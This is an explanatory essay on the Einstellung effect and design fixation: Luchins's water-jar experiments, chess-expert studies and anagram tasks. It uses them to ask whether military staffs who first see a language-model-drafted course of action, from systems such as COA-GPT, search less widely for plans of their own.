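# Design fixation and the Einstellung effect as precedents for fixation on machine-drafted military plans

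## How a military staff builds a plan and where a machine draft enters

Design fixation and the Einstellung effect are two findings from experimental psychology that show how a solution already in view can stop people from finding a better one. In the Einstellung effect (the German word means roughly "mental set"), people miss a better solution because a familiar one comes to mind first. Abraham Luchins gave the classic demonstration in 1942, with puzzles in which a practised method kept people from seeing a much shorter one. Design fixation occurs when a designer's later ideas narrow toward an example solution or an early idea. In the first experiments on it, designers who saw a sample design before starting work tended to copy its features, including its faults, into their own.

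Language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can now write a candidate plan for a military operation within seconds. If the findings on design fixation and the Einstellung effect carry over, officers who see such a plan first may search less widely for plans of their own. It is unclear whether they do, because the classic experiments used puzzles and small design tasks. A military staff is a trained group that follows a written procedure, and parts of that procedure exist to keep the group from settling on a plan too early.

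### The seven steps and the five tests

A planning staff is the group of officers who analyse a mission, develop and compare ways of carrying it out, and write the order for a commander. In the US Army, the staff follows the military decision-making process, which the Army's *Staff Organization and Operations* (1997) divides into seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course-of-action development, course-of-action analysis, course-of-action comparison, course-of-action approval, and orders production. A course of action, or COA, is a possible way of carrying out the whole mission, developed in enough detail for the staff to compare it with others. The Army has since reorganised its manuals and now describes the process in *Planning and Orders Production* (2022). The account below follows the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook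 for junior leaders.

The first two steps concern the problem. When they receive the mission, the commander and staff work out how much time they have and whether to abbreviate the process. In mission analysis, the staff studies the higher headquarters' order, the enemy and the terrain, lists its tasks and constraints, and drafts statements of the problem and the mission. The commander then issues planning guidance and an intent, which gives the operation's purpose and the conditions that should hold at its end. The staff also chooses the criteria it will later use to compare COAs, such as simplicity or control of the civilian population. The Center for Army Lessons Learned says that choosing them this early helps remove a source of bias. Army doctrine thus already treats the order in which a staff sees things as something that can distort its judgement.

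COA development, the third step, has eight parts. The staff compares its own strength with the enemy's, generates options, and works out how many units each task needs. It then writes a broad concept for each option, assigns headquarters to groups of units, and prepares a short statement and a sketch. Finally it briefs the commander, and the COAs worth keeping go forward, sometimes modified. Most of the search for alternatives happens when the staff generates options. The preferred technique for this is brainstorming, which takes time and imagination but produces the widest range of choices. In the later parts, the staff mostly elaborates ideas it already has.

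Each prospective COA must pass five tests:

- Feasible: the force can accomplish the mission with the time, space and resources it has.
- Acceptable: the advantage justifies the cost and the risk.
- Suitable: the COA accomplishes the mission within the commander's intent and guidance.
- Distinguishable: the COA differs significantly from the others, for instance in its scheme of manoeuvre, its phasing or its use of reserves.
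- Complete: the COA covers the decisive operation (the main action, around which the commander builds everything else), the shaping operations that create the conditions for it, the sustaining operations that keep both going, and the tasks to perform.

A staff can apply four of these tests to a single COA. Only the distinguishability test requires comparing COAs, so it is the one doctrinal check on variety, meaning the number of different kinds of idea rather than the total number of ideas. It is a fairly weak check. Two COAs that attack along the same route could arguably pass it if their phasing and reserves differ, and a set of COAs can pass while omitting the best available idea.

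Staffs fell short of the textbook procedure well before language models arrived. The Center for Army Lessons Learned calls it a "common pitfall" to develop one good course of action (COA) among several throwaway ones. Units short of time often omit steps, and they typically finish much of their mission analysis during COA development, when they should already understand the problem. The planning guidance can also contain a solution, because it should name specific COAs for the staff to examine and rule out any that the commander will not accept. A staff may therefore receive an early example from a human superior. Any fair test of machine drafts has to compare them with the work of staffs that plan this way. If the test uses the textbook procedure as its baseline, habits that staffs already had would be mistaken for effects of the machine.

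In the four remaining steps, the staff wargames each COA against likely enemy responses and compares the results, the commander approves one COA, and the staff turns it into an order. Wargaming can improve a COA, sometimes substantially, but an approach that nobody proposed in the third step is unlikely to win the comparison in the fifth.

### What a machine draft contains

A machine draft is a complete COA written by a language model, which the staff sees before developing its own. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), two researchers at the US Army's research laboratory, built an early published system of this kind, COA-GPT, on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They put instructions and excerpts of military doctrine in the model's prompt rather than retraining it. The material covers forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and the standard offensive and defensive tasks. The user then adds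 the mission objective, a description of the terrain, and a list of all friendly and enemy units with their types and positions. One version also accepts a map image.

The test scenario was a river crossing in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross from the west bank to the east over four bridges, destroy seventeen enemy units and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. COA-GPT returns several COAs, each with a name, a purpose and a sketch. One sample, "Operation Multiple Bridges", secures crossings at several points and then concentrates the force for an attack on the objective. Each COA also gives every unit a command, either to move to a point and fight any enemy it meets or to engage a particular enemy unit.

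The human part begins once these options exist. The commander picks one, types comments, and receives a revised version, so a final COA can be ready in a few minutes. The experiment used the same two comments each time. The first told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second assigned one bridge to the scout unit and split most of the remaining force into two groups that would advance on the enemy artillery. Goecks and Waytowich report that the system outperformed their baselines, which included a human expert, in speed and in alignment with the mission's goals. However, the enemy was the game's own software defending fixed positions. And because the comments were scripted, the experiment tested the model's ability to take correction but not what a staff would have come up with by itself.

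These early outputs were thin by the Army's own tests. A COA in the experiment consisted of a name, a brief description of the strategy and the unit commands, with no separate provision for sustaining operations. But COA-GPT gave every unit its task from the start, which made its drafts more finished in that respect than a human draft at the same stage. Under doctrine, planners first array generic units and wait to assign missions to particular ones. A machine draft puts a named operation with a sketch next to the phrases and rough arrows of a staff that is still brainstorming.

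Later trials were closer to real planning. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted AIP, a commercial platform from the software company Palantir, to COA development and tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. AIP produced effective plans for some scenarios, but its outputs were inconsistent and it handled graphics poorly. Models have improved since then, so these problems may no longer apply.

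Speed is the more durable feature. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system (not necessarily a language model) built COAs in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97 percent of its solutions viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their solutions were rated viable. Richards and Arrington caution that the vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand and that the whole exercise was a two-week sprint. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution", a starting point that experienced planners still had to finish. That is a sensible way to use a draft, but it is also where fixation would matter most, because the planners start from the machine's idea.

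Current proposals would bring the machine in earlier still. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), the South Korean defence and university researchers Park, Shim and Kim describe a design that runs from the study of enemy and terrain through to execution and the assessment afterwards. A language model would interpret the higher headquarters' plan during mission analysis, and the system would combine text with photographs, video and speech. In COA-GPT a human still described the problem and the model supplied solutions, whereas under the South Korean design a staff could receive the machine's interpretation of the problem as well as its solutions. The design remains a proposal, and Park and colleagues note that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature real systems are.

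### How far staffs use these tools at the end of 2026

Access to language models is now widespread in the US military. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for them, had reached 1.5 million users by the time Nichols wrote *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026). In August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot whose uses extend to planning and logistics documents, according to Richards and Arrington. More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). NATO announced in August 2026 that its own version was fully operational, and *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) reports that some 550 people have used it in exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre.

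These figures measure access to a platform, not how many staffs receive complete COAs from a model. The same total includes people who use GenAI.mil to tidy an email and people who use it to plan a brigade attack. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, comes closer to drafting COAs because it turns intelligence and operational data into options for commanders within seconds. But *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) lists its purposes as battle management, decision support and targeting, and an option for striking a target covers much less than a COA.

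The closest thing to machine planning in standing headquarters seems to be Thunderforge, a Pentagon project at the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Its best-known figure, a 36 percent cut in planning time, comes from *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement by Scale AI, which sells the software. Schroder and colleagues found AI in use at general-staff level but a large gap at the lower tactical echelons, although the US government had asked companies in 2024 for ways to automate COA development for battalions. Even at the Pentagon, Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, saw little sign of a revolution in office work.

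Some staffs also use AI at a different point in the process. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, reports that 32 students at the Army's staff college used an AI agent to wargame COAs in a one-day exercise. They played nine turns, compared with about two in a usual dice-driven game. This is COA analysis, the fourth step, and the students already had COAs to test, so no machine draft preceded their own search. Public evidence indicates that some senior headquarters are trying out machine drafts, but it is unknown how many staffs see one before they have thought of anything themselves.

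### Fixation, anchoring and over-trust

An early draft can mislead a staff through fixation or through two better-known biases that are easily confused with it. In the river crossing example, a machine draft might send the force over the four bridges, with an estimated crossing time of six hours.

Anchoring occurs when a number people have just seen pulls their own estimates toward it. If the staff's engineers would have estimated twelve hours on their own but say eight after seeing the draft, its figure has anchored them. Over-trust in automation means accepting a machine's advice when there is good reason to reject it. A staff that keeps a bridge in the plan after its own patrol has reported the bridge destroyed is over-trusting the draft. Fixation can occur even in a staff that trusts the machine very little. For example, officers who dislike the draft might throw it out and write three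 COAs of their own, but have the force cross by bridge in all three because nobody thought of looking for a ford upstream.

Fixation concerns which solutions come to mind, while over-trust concerns which advice people accept. The difference matters because most published warnings are about acceptance. Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, examines COA-GPT as an experimental system in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, cautions against overreliance on algorithmic outputs, and wants human judgement to remain indispensable. A staff could follow that advice, check each line of the draft and correct every error, and still never consider the ford, because checking covers only what is in the draft.

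Researchers also measure these biases differently. They detect anchoring by comparing numerical estimates from people who saw different figures, and over-trust by counting how often people accept advice that the researchers know to be wrong. Fixation shows only in what people produce themselves, so measuring it requires a comparison group that never saw the draft and a record of every idea each group had. A headquarters that logs only whether officers accepted, edited or rejected the machine's COA would have useful data on over-trust but almost none on fixation.

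None of this establishes that machine drafts narrow a staff's thinking. A draft might contain an approach that no officer on the staff would have found, or save several hours that the staff then spends looking for other approaches. Much depends on how a staff's own search changes when it receives a finished plan before it starts looking.

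## How a practised method hides a simpler one

In his 1942 demonstration, the American psychologist Luchins gave puzzles about jars of water to thousands of people, from schoolchildren to adults. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, traces the idea to unpublished experiments that the psychologists Zener and Duncker ran in Berlin between 1925 and 1930. Zener and Duncker got people used to solving one type of problem in one way, and most of those people then overlooked an obvious solution to a test problem.

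### The water-jar experiment

The participant has three imaginary jars, A, B and C, and as much water as needed to measure out a target amount. Each jar holds a stated amount but has no markings, so the only way to measure is to fill a jar completely and pour from it into another. A warm-up problem uses jars of 29 and 3 units with a target of 20, which the participant can reach by filling the large jar and pouring off 3 units three times.

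The set problems come next and teach the method. In one of them, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The participant fills B, fills A from it (leaving 106), and then fills C from it twice (leaving 100). The same formula, B − A − 2C, solves all the other set problems, which use different numbers.

The seventh problem looks like the ones before it. Jars A, B and C hold 23, 49 and 3 units, and the target is 20. The practised formula works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does filling A and then filling C from it once (23 − 3 = 20). Such two-solution problems are easy to construct, because B − A − 2C and A − C give the same answer whenever B = 2A + C (here, 49 = 46 + 3). The eighth problem also has two solutions. Its jars hold 15, 39 and 3 units, the target is 18, and the short method is to add A and C.

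The practised method fails in the ninth problem, where the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the target is 25. The long formula gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, while 28 − 3 gives the right answer. The next two problems can again be solved by either method, and they show whether people return to the long one after having to abandon it.

According to the summary in *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), over 80 percent of participants missed the short method on the two-solution problems, and 64 percent failed the one-solution problem. In a control group that skipped the set problems and began with the two-solution ones, only 5 percent failed the one-solution problem. The effect was also large among college students. Shulman reports that in one group of freshmen, 77 percent of the solutions to the first pair of two-solution problems used the long method.

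Almost everyone in the control group solved the one-solution problem without the practice, so the practice must have got in the way. On a two-solution problem the long method produces a correct answer, so people do not realise they need to look further, as Bilalić and colleagues point out. On the one-solution problem they can see that their method has failed, but some participants still gave up and called the problem impossible, according to Bilalić and McLeod's *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2014).

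### What made the effect stronger or weaker

In the best known of Luchins's many variations, pupils wrote "Don't be blind" on their papers after the sixth problem, just before the first two-solution problem. More than half of them then used the short method on the problems that followed. Others seem to have treated the phrase as just more words to remember. The warning gave no hint about what to look for, so its success suggests that many people could find the short method once they had a reason to look.

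Other remedies helped less. In a 1950 paper, Luchins and Edith Luchins judged that attempts to prevent or weaken the set had "on the whole" been ineffective, according to the abstract reproduced by Psychology Software Tools. Shulman describes one of their newer attempts, in which participants handled real jars and fluid instead of numbers on paper, but this did not help much either. Luchins and Luchins blamed the attitudes people bring to arithmetic and to problem solving in general.

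Time pressure made people more likely to miss the simpler method. In the harshest version of his experiment, Luchins told 98 schoolchildren that the test was timed, that their teachers and principal would review it, and that it would affect their grades. The experimenters also remarked that the children were slower than younger classes, and some of the children were in tears. Only 3 solved the one-solution problem, a failure rate of 97 percent, compared with 58 percent under ordinary conditions. Because the children were also frightened and humiliated, we cannot tell how much of the difference was due to time pressure. In a 1950 experiment that Shulman also describes, Rokeach varied only the time between seeing a problem and writing down the answer, and the groups with less time gave more long solutions.

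In at least one study, stress without time pressure had a narrower effect, apparently making it harder to abandon a practised method without making people more likely to start relying on it. In a 1950 doctoral thesis that Shulman summarises, Harris put participants under stress using, for example, an abusive experimenter, an unsolvable problem, and a bogus personality-test diagnosis of "neurotic tendencies". These participants had more trouble than the unstressed group giving up the practised method on the one-solution problem, but used it no more often on the two-solution problem.

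The effect appeared in participants of different ages and intelligence scores. Luchins compared 140 fifth-graders with 79 college students and 21 older adults. Reliance on the long method before the one-solution problem rose with age, but the students did best on the one-solution problem itself. It defeated 56 percent of them, compared with 68 percent of the children and 69 percent of the older adults, though the gap between students and older adults is uncertain because the oldest group was so small. Among the children in the original study, intelligence scores had little to do with who fell into the set. The effect does not depend on arithmetic either. Luchins found a similar pattern with pencil-and-paper mazes in which a winding path had worked several times before a straight one became available.

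### How much practice it takes

Luchins believed that the number of set problems made no difference beyond the first, but he never tested this systematically. Crooks and McNeil tested it in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (2009) by randomly assigning undergraduates to solve 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 set problems before the test problems. Each student worked alone at a computer and was told to be quick but accurate. The researchers excluded 16 people who had already heard of the puzzle and 10 because of procedural errors, leaving 81.

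| Set problems first | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both two-solution problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the one-solution problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both later two-solution problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

Crooks and McNeil conclude that Luchins was wrong, and that flexibility falls steadily as practice increases. This is true of their overall score, which combines all five test problems, but the pattern differs between types of problem. On the first two-solution problems, most of the drop came after a single set problem, when use of the short method fell from 76 to 22 percent, so Luchins was not far off about that part of the test. On the one-solution problem, students did about as well after ten set problems as after none, and did worse only after 20 and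 40. It seems to take very little practice to stop people noticing a better method while the old one still works, and much more to stop them finding it once the old one fails.

The percentages imply groups of 9 to 21 people, so one person can move a result by up to 11 points, and the trend on the one-solution problem only just reached statistical significance. The last row is the least reliable, because it implies that about 52 students used the short method on both later problems, while the paper's text gives 44. Students who solved 40 set problems also spent up to half an hour longer on the task, and may simply have been tired or bored. Crooks and McNeil doubt this, because those students solved their last set problem much faster than their first, but they accept that a future study should separate the effects of practice and time.

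The study also shows that Luchins's best-known figure, a 64 percent failure rate on the one-solution problem, does not apply to every group with similar practice. After five set problems, roughly the amount of practice Luchins used, every student in this sample solved the one-solution problem. In both studies 5 percent of the control group failed, so the disagreement is about the effect of practice, not the difficulty of the problem. The setting may explain the difference, since students in a quiet cubicle with no classmates or teacher may find it easier to start again after a failed attempt.

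### Whether reusing a method is a mistake

In 1951, Shulman objected to the whole experiment on the grounds that the short method saves almost no time or energy. A practised participant can solve a two-solution problem by the long method in a few seconds, and stopping to look for a shorter one would probably take longer. On this view, participants who keep using the long method are making sensible use of what they have learned. People do the same in most of daily life, repeating a method that works instead of trying alternatives each time.

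Binz and Schulz (2021), in *Reconstructing the Einstellung effect*, turned this idea into a computational model. They reconstructed the data from Luchins's conditions and asked whether a decision-maker with limited time would behave as his participants did. Their model starts with prior preferences among methods and adjusts them for the problem at hand, weighing the expected reward against the time needed to decide. It assumes that people prefer solutions that take little physical effort, avoid mentally demanding computation, and learn what kind of problem they usually face. Binz and Schulz report that the model reproduces all of Luchins's effects only when it includes all three assumptions.

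Models of this general type often give each method a weight equal to its prior probability multiplied by exp(β × value). The value is the reward minus the effort, and β is higher when the person can give the problem more thought. As an invented example, suppose practice has left a prior of 95 percent on the long method and 5 percent on the short one. On a problem that both methods solve, the short method is worth 9 and the long one 8, because it takes more pouring. With β = 1, the person chooses the short method about 13 percent of the time. With β = 0.2, as under time pressure, this falls to about 6 percent. Favouring the long method doesn't look irrational in either case, since the person gives up only one unit of value by using it.

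The one-solution problem is a harder test for this account, because the long method is now worth nothing. In the example, a person with β = 1 would almost always switch, while a person with β = 0.2 would switch only about a quarter of the time. The model can therefore produce failures on the one-solution problem if thinking takes a lot of effort compared with what is at stake, and in a laboratory little is at stake. Participants may also have reasonably inferred that every problem in the series has the same solution, and that one it doesn't solve probably contains a misprint.

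Still, the effort of searching cannot explain everything. If 95 percent of the control group solved the one-solution problem, the short method took little effort to find for someone who had not practised the long one. Practice must therefore have made the short method harder to find, not just less worth looking for. The model can account for this if practice lowers the prior on the short method, but that is close to Luchins's original claim.

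There is also evidence that people miss the short method while they are trying to find it. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a paper on attention deficit disorder that reviews the jar experiments, describes think-aloud records in which participants looking for an alternative kept starting with the wrong jar. Telling people to find the shortest solution does not remove the problem. In *Mind the Trap*, Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2012) gave students a letter maze with the same structure as the jar task and strongly emphasised the shortest route in their instructions. Two groups of 32 students still averaged rigidity scores of 3.5 and 2.8 out of 6.

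*Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* distinguishes a forced switch, where the known method has stopped working, from an optional switch, where it still works but a better one may exist. After five or ten set problems, Crooks and McNeil's students mostly kept the long method when switching was optional and all dropped it when switching was forced, much as the rational account would predict. After 40 set problems, more than half failed even the forced switch. Economy of effort explains the effect of light practice well, but it explains the effect of heavy practice less well unless fatigue caused the failures.

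Reusing a familiar method can be rational and still lead to a worse result. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much better the overlooked method is, which a person cannot know without looking for it. In the jar task, reuse wastes a few seconds of pouring, but the loss would be far greater in a problem where the overlooked method was much better.

### The jar task as a test of personality

Psychologists soon began to use the jars to measure how rigid a person is. Greenberg and colleagues did this to study meditation. Participants earned one rigidity point for each test problem on which they used the long formula, and one for each one-solution problem that took them more than 60 seconds. Fourteen experienced meditators scored lower than 21 people who had signed up for their first retreat. In a second experiment, students randomly assigned to a meditation course scored lower than students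 on a waiting list.

Such a score probably does not measure a stable trait. Someone who is slow at arithmetic can earn points for rigidity just by taking more than a minute. The score also depends on how people approach the puzzle, and Sovansky Winter and Ohlsson, in *Strategy Specificity as a Predictor of Mental Set on the Water Jar Task*, note that researchers still disagree about which strategies people use. They identified several, and found that the likelihood of a mental set was related to how specific the strategy was. The test is also hard to repeat, because the one-solution problem reveals the short method. For this reason, Greenberg and colleagues used the letter maze before the course and the jars afterwards.

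According to Shulman, Luchins thought the effect came from special factors in the situation, not from a general human tendency. The evidence on practice and time pressure mostly supports him. A headquarters would learn little about which officers could resist a familiar plan by giving them the jar test, since the same officer might pass after five practice problems and fail after forty.

### Repeated success with one method

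In all these experiments, repeated success with one method builds the set. Crooks and McNeil's students solved at least 95 percent of their set problems, however many they were given, so each additional problem was almost always another success with the same formula. In Greenberg and colleagues' first experiment, participants had to solve six set problems correctly before they saw a two-solution problem. Because practice and success increase together in these designs, the experiments cannot show whether repetition without success would have the same effect.

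Knowing a better method beforehand may not prevent fixation. Shulman let ten hungry rats learn a direct path to food, then used a harness to force them along a zigzag path about fifty times. When he took the harness off, the rats often kept to the zigzag path, although the direct one was open. Rats in a maze differ greatly from officers planning an operation, but the result suggests that repetition can displace a method the learner already has.

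Luchins's participants had this history of success, but a staff that sees a single machine draft has not practised the draft's solution or succeeded with it before. A staff that has used the same planning tool successfully many times might be closer to Luchins's participants. The jar experiments also do not show what happens to experts, because solving five puzzles does not give someone expertise. Bilalić and colleagues tested chess players, who had used familiar methods successfully for years.

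## How the first workable idea holds an expert's attention

Chess players already have familiar methods, so an experimenter does not have to teach them one, as Luchins did with his jar problems. Because players also have ratings, the experimenter can measure how much a familiar method impairs their performance. The Elo scale rates players by their results against one another, with a mean of about 1500 and a standard deviation of 200. Bilalić and colleagues tested players at least three standard deviations above that mean, who would all count as experts in most research on skill.

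### A five-move mate and a three-move mate

In the main test position, White can win in five moves with a smothered mate, a sequence that young players learn early. White sacrifices the queen to draw a black piece onto the king's escape square, and a knight then gives checkmate. White also has a less familiar mate in three, which begins with the same queen check and diverges on the second move. The control position differs only in the placement of a black bishop, which now guards the square the knight needs. This rules out the smothered mate but not the shorter one. The main position therefore corresponds to the two-solution problems in the jar experiments, and the control position to the one-solution problems.

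Bilalić and colleagues took the idea from a 1990 study by Saariluoma. When a familiar but inferior solution was available, Saariluoma's players chose the best solution only 11 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent in a second group whose positions ruled out the familiar one. Each group had only six players, most of the players were fairly weak, and Saariluoma did not test whether those who missed the better solution could find it once the familiar one was removed.

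Bilalić and colleagues asked 34 chess experts to find the shortest way to win, gave them unlimited time and had them think aloud. Those who missed the three-move mate then saw a second position in which it was the only solution. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only the second position. Their results showed how hard the mate was to find without a competing solution.

| Level | Standard deviations above the mean | Players | Found the short mate, two-solution position | Found the short mate, one-solution position |
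|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 5.5 | 6 | 100% | not tested |
| International Master | 5 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 3 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | 8 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | 8 | not tested | 0% |

Every expert noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one. The successful players did not search for longer. Grandmasters found the short mate after searching for a median of 7 more seconds, and the International Masters and Masters who found it took 9 and 10 seconds. The players who missed it gave up after 8 or 9 seconds. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the better players were not simply trying harder, and these times support that conclusion.

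The times also suggest that many players stopped too early. Once the smothered mate was gone, Candidate Masters took an average of 120 seconds to find the short mate, and Masters took 44. A Candidate Master who searched for 8 seconds in the two-solution position had therefore spent only a small part of the time usually needed to find the short mate. The players were not under time pressure, but they already had a forced win, and nothing on the board indicated that they should keep looking.

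### An impairment of three standard deviations

Bilalić and colleagues measured the effect by asking how weak a player would have to be to do equally badly without the distraction. International Masters whose position contained the smothered mate found the shorter mate about as often as Class A players whose position did not (50 and 63 percent). Masters did about as well as Class B players (18 and 13 percent), and no Candidate Masters or Class C players found it. In each pair, the experts were about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points, stronger. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 3 percent of the points in their games.

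This estimate is rough because it rests on so few players. Half of the International Masters is three people, and 13 percent of the Class B players is one. The comparison between Candidate Masters and Class C players is weaker still, because neither group could score below zero, so the real impairment may have been larger. The figure also describes only success at finding one particular mate, so it does not mean that a distracted Master would lose a game to an average club player.

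A second experiment makes the estimate more credible because it used several positions and groups of twelve experts. Bilalić and colleagues gave 36 other experts five minutes on each of five positions and asked for the best move, as in an ordinary game. On the four harder positions, grandmasters and International Masters found the best move 92 percent of the time, Masters 69 percent and Candidate Masters 35 percent. Weaker players saw versions of these positions without the familiar solution, and Class A players scored 91 percent, Class B 66 percent and Class C 47 percent. The familiar solution had again reduced the experts' performance to roughly that of players about three standard deviations weaker. All the experts who missed a best move found it when they saw the version without the familiar solution.

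Strong players underestimated this effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed twelve experts both mates from the first experiment and asked how many of their peers would find the shorter one. The experts guessed 74 percent of Masters and 59 percent of Candidate Masters, but the true figures were 18 percent and none. One said that "no Master would miss" it. Hindsight may explain part of the error, because a mate looks obvious to someone who has just seen it. The guesses for the second experiment were closer but still too high, at 89 percent for Masters and 73 percent for Candidate Masters.

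### What the players looked at while they searched

The spoken reports could not explain why players missed a mate that they were able to find. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) summarises a follow-up study in which researchers recorded where two new groups of Candidate Masters looked, one group working on the two-solution position and the other on the one-solution position.

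The method relies on the two mates using different parts of the board. Three squares matter only for the smothered mate, and four others matter only for the short one. The researchers divided each player's time before answering into six periods: the first 10 seconds, four equal parts of the time in between, and the last 5 seconds. They then calculated the share of each period that the player spent looking at each set of squares.

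Nobody in the two-solution group found the short mate, though all of them said they had looked for a shorter solution after spotting the smothered mate. As they searched, their eyes kept returning to the squares of the smothered mate and spent little time on those of the short one. Players in the one-solution group at first looked about equally at both sets of squares. Shortly before announcing the answer, they began to concentrate on the squares needed for the short mate, and all of them solved the problem.

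Bilalić and colleagues explain the failure as a loop. A familiar feature of the position activates a schema, which is stored knowledge about how to handle that kind of situation. The schema directs attention to the features that matter for its own solution. The player therefore mostly takes in information that fits this solution, so it looks more convincing and the player is less likely to notice evidence for an alternative. This doesn't feel like bias to the player. According to Bilalić and McLeod, when the researchers told players that the quick mate had been available in the earlier position too, one replied, "No, it is impossible," and insisted that it must have been a different problem.

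The eye movements are good evidence that the players searched more narrowly than they believed, but weaker evidence that their narrow gaze caused the failure. A player still thinking about the smothered mate for another reason, such as checking that it works, would also look at its squares. The sample was small too. By Bilalić and McLeod's account, the two-solution group had five players, all tested on one position.

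The familiar solution also slowed players after it had stopped working. Players who had just failed on the two-solution position took 78 seconds on average to solve the one-solution position, whereas equally skilled players who had not seen the earlier position took 37. The slower group had already studied an almost identical board, which should have helped. Bilalić and colleagues infer that the smothered mate was still distracting them. Some of the delay may instead have come from players working out what had changed between the two positions.

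Bilalić and McLeod also give 37 seconds as the average time before players on the two-solution position declared the smothered mate to be the shortest. The repeated figure may be a coincidence or a slip. If both figures are right, these players spent about as long on the position as a fresh player needed to find the short mate, which makes it harder to attribute their failure to stopping early. That explanation is more plausible for the first experiment, where the searches were much shorter.

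### When the familiar move is a blunder

In all but one of the positions described so far, the familiar solution was good. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested what happens when it is bad. They recruited 17 experts with an average Canadian rating of 2223 and 17 unrated but active club players, whom they call novices. Each player had up to three minutes per position to choose White's best move. In four of the twelve positions, a familiar checkmate seemed possible in one corner of the board, but Black's pieces prevented it and the best move was elsewhere. The other eight positions were fillers to disguise the purpose of the experiment.

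In one of the four test positions, the familiar move improved White's position without giving mate. Eight of 17 experts and eight of 17 novices chose it. In the other three positions, the familiar move was a blunder that lost material or badly weakened White's position. No expert chose a blunder, and most novices avoided them too.

The eye movements followed the same division. Experts first looked at the tempting corner after 0.4 seconds on average, and novices after 0.7. In the position with the good familiar move, the players who went on to choose that move kept looking at the corner throughout, and the experts among them did not differ from the novices on this measure. The nine experts who found a best move gradually looked away. In the blunder positions, both experts and novices gradually looked away.

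Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder provides feedback, because a player who calculates the move discovers that it fails and has a reason to search again. A move that helps somewhat gives the player no such reason, just as the long method gave solvers none on Luchins's two-solution jar problems.

This explanation is plausible but rests on very few positions. The good familiar move appeared in only one position and the blunders in three, and the positions differed in many other ways. A cleaner test would change the quality of the familiar move and keep the rest of the position almost the same. The study also had no version of the first position without the familiar move, so we do not know how many of the eight novices could have found the best move in its absence. In interviews afterwards, the researchers found that two of the eight experts and four of the eight novices who chose the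 good familiar move had not ruled out that it led to checkmate. Those six had miscalculated, which is a different mistake from settling for an adequate move.

The earlier work also shows that bad ideas are not always easier to drop. Bilalić and colleagues note that the familiar move leads to a forced loss in one of the four harder positions of their second experiment. Only 13 percent of Candidate Masters found the best move in that position, against 33 to 50 percent in the other three, and the strongest group also had its lowest score there, 75 percent. When the familiar move was unavailable, 88 percent of Class B players found the best move, so it was not unusually hard to find.

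A flawed solution seems to lose its hold only on people who detect the flaw, which would reconcile the two results. Sheridan and Reingold's experts apparently saw that the blunders failed, since most said in the interviews that Black was defending well or that they had ruled out the attack. In the other study, every player noticed the losing move first, and many chose it, presumably because the refutation was hard to see.

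Sheridan and Reingold's data also complicate the use of looking time to measure fixation. The experts who found a best move returned to the tempting corner more often as the trial went on, but for shorter periods. Some explained that they had been working out how the new move would affect the pieces there, so looking at the squares of a familiar solution can be part of developing a better one. Sheridan and Reingold therefore recommend counting separate visits to an area as well as measuring the total time spent on it.

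### Familiar words in anagrams

Chess positions are hard to construct, so these studies use few of them. Anagrams allow many more trials, and nearly every adult is an expert on familiar words. Ellis and Reingold (2014), in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, gave 60 students 72 problems each. Each problem showed three letters in the centre and three more around them, and the student had to make a five-letter word from the central letters and two of the others. The sixth letter was a decoy. In half the problems the central letters formed a word, such as CUT when the answer was TOUCH, and in the other half they were scrambled, as in TCU.

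Students took about 14 percent longer to reach a correct answer when the centre was a familiar word (15.3 seconds compared with 13.4). They also solved slightly fewer of these problems (52 percent compared with 54), but that difference could easily be chance. The effect was far milder than the one in chess.

The eye movements did not match the chess findings either. Students showed no bias towards the central letters when these formed a word. Each look at the centre was shorter than when the letters were scrambled, and each look at the surrounding letters was longer. Ellis and Reingold suggest that a word is easy to hold in memory, so students could look elsewhere, but hard to break up and combine with new letters. The students may still have been preoccupied with the word in a way the eye tracker could not detect.

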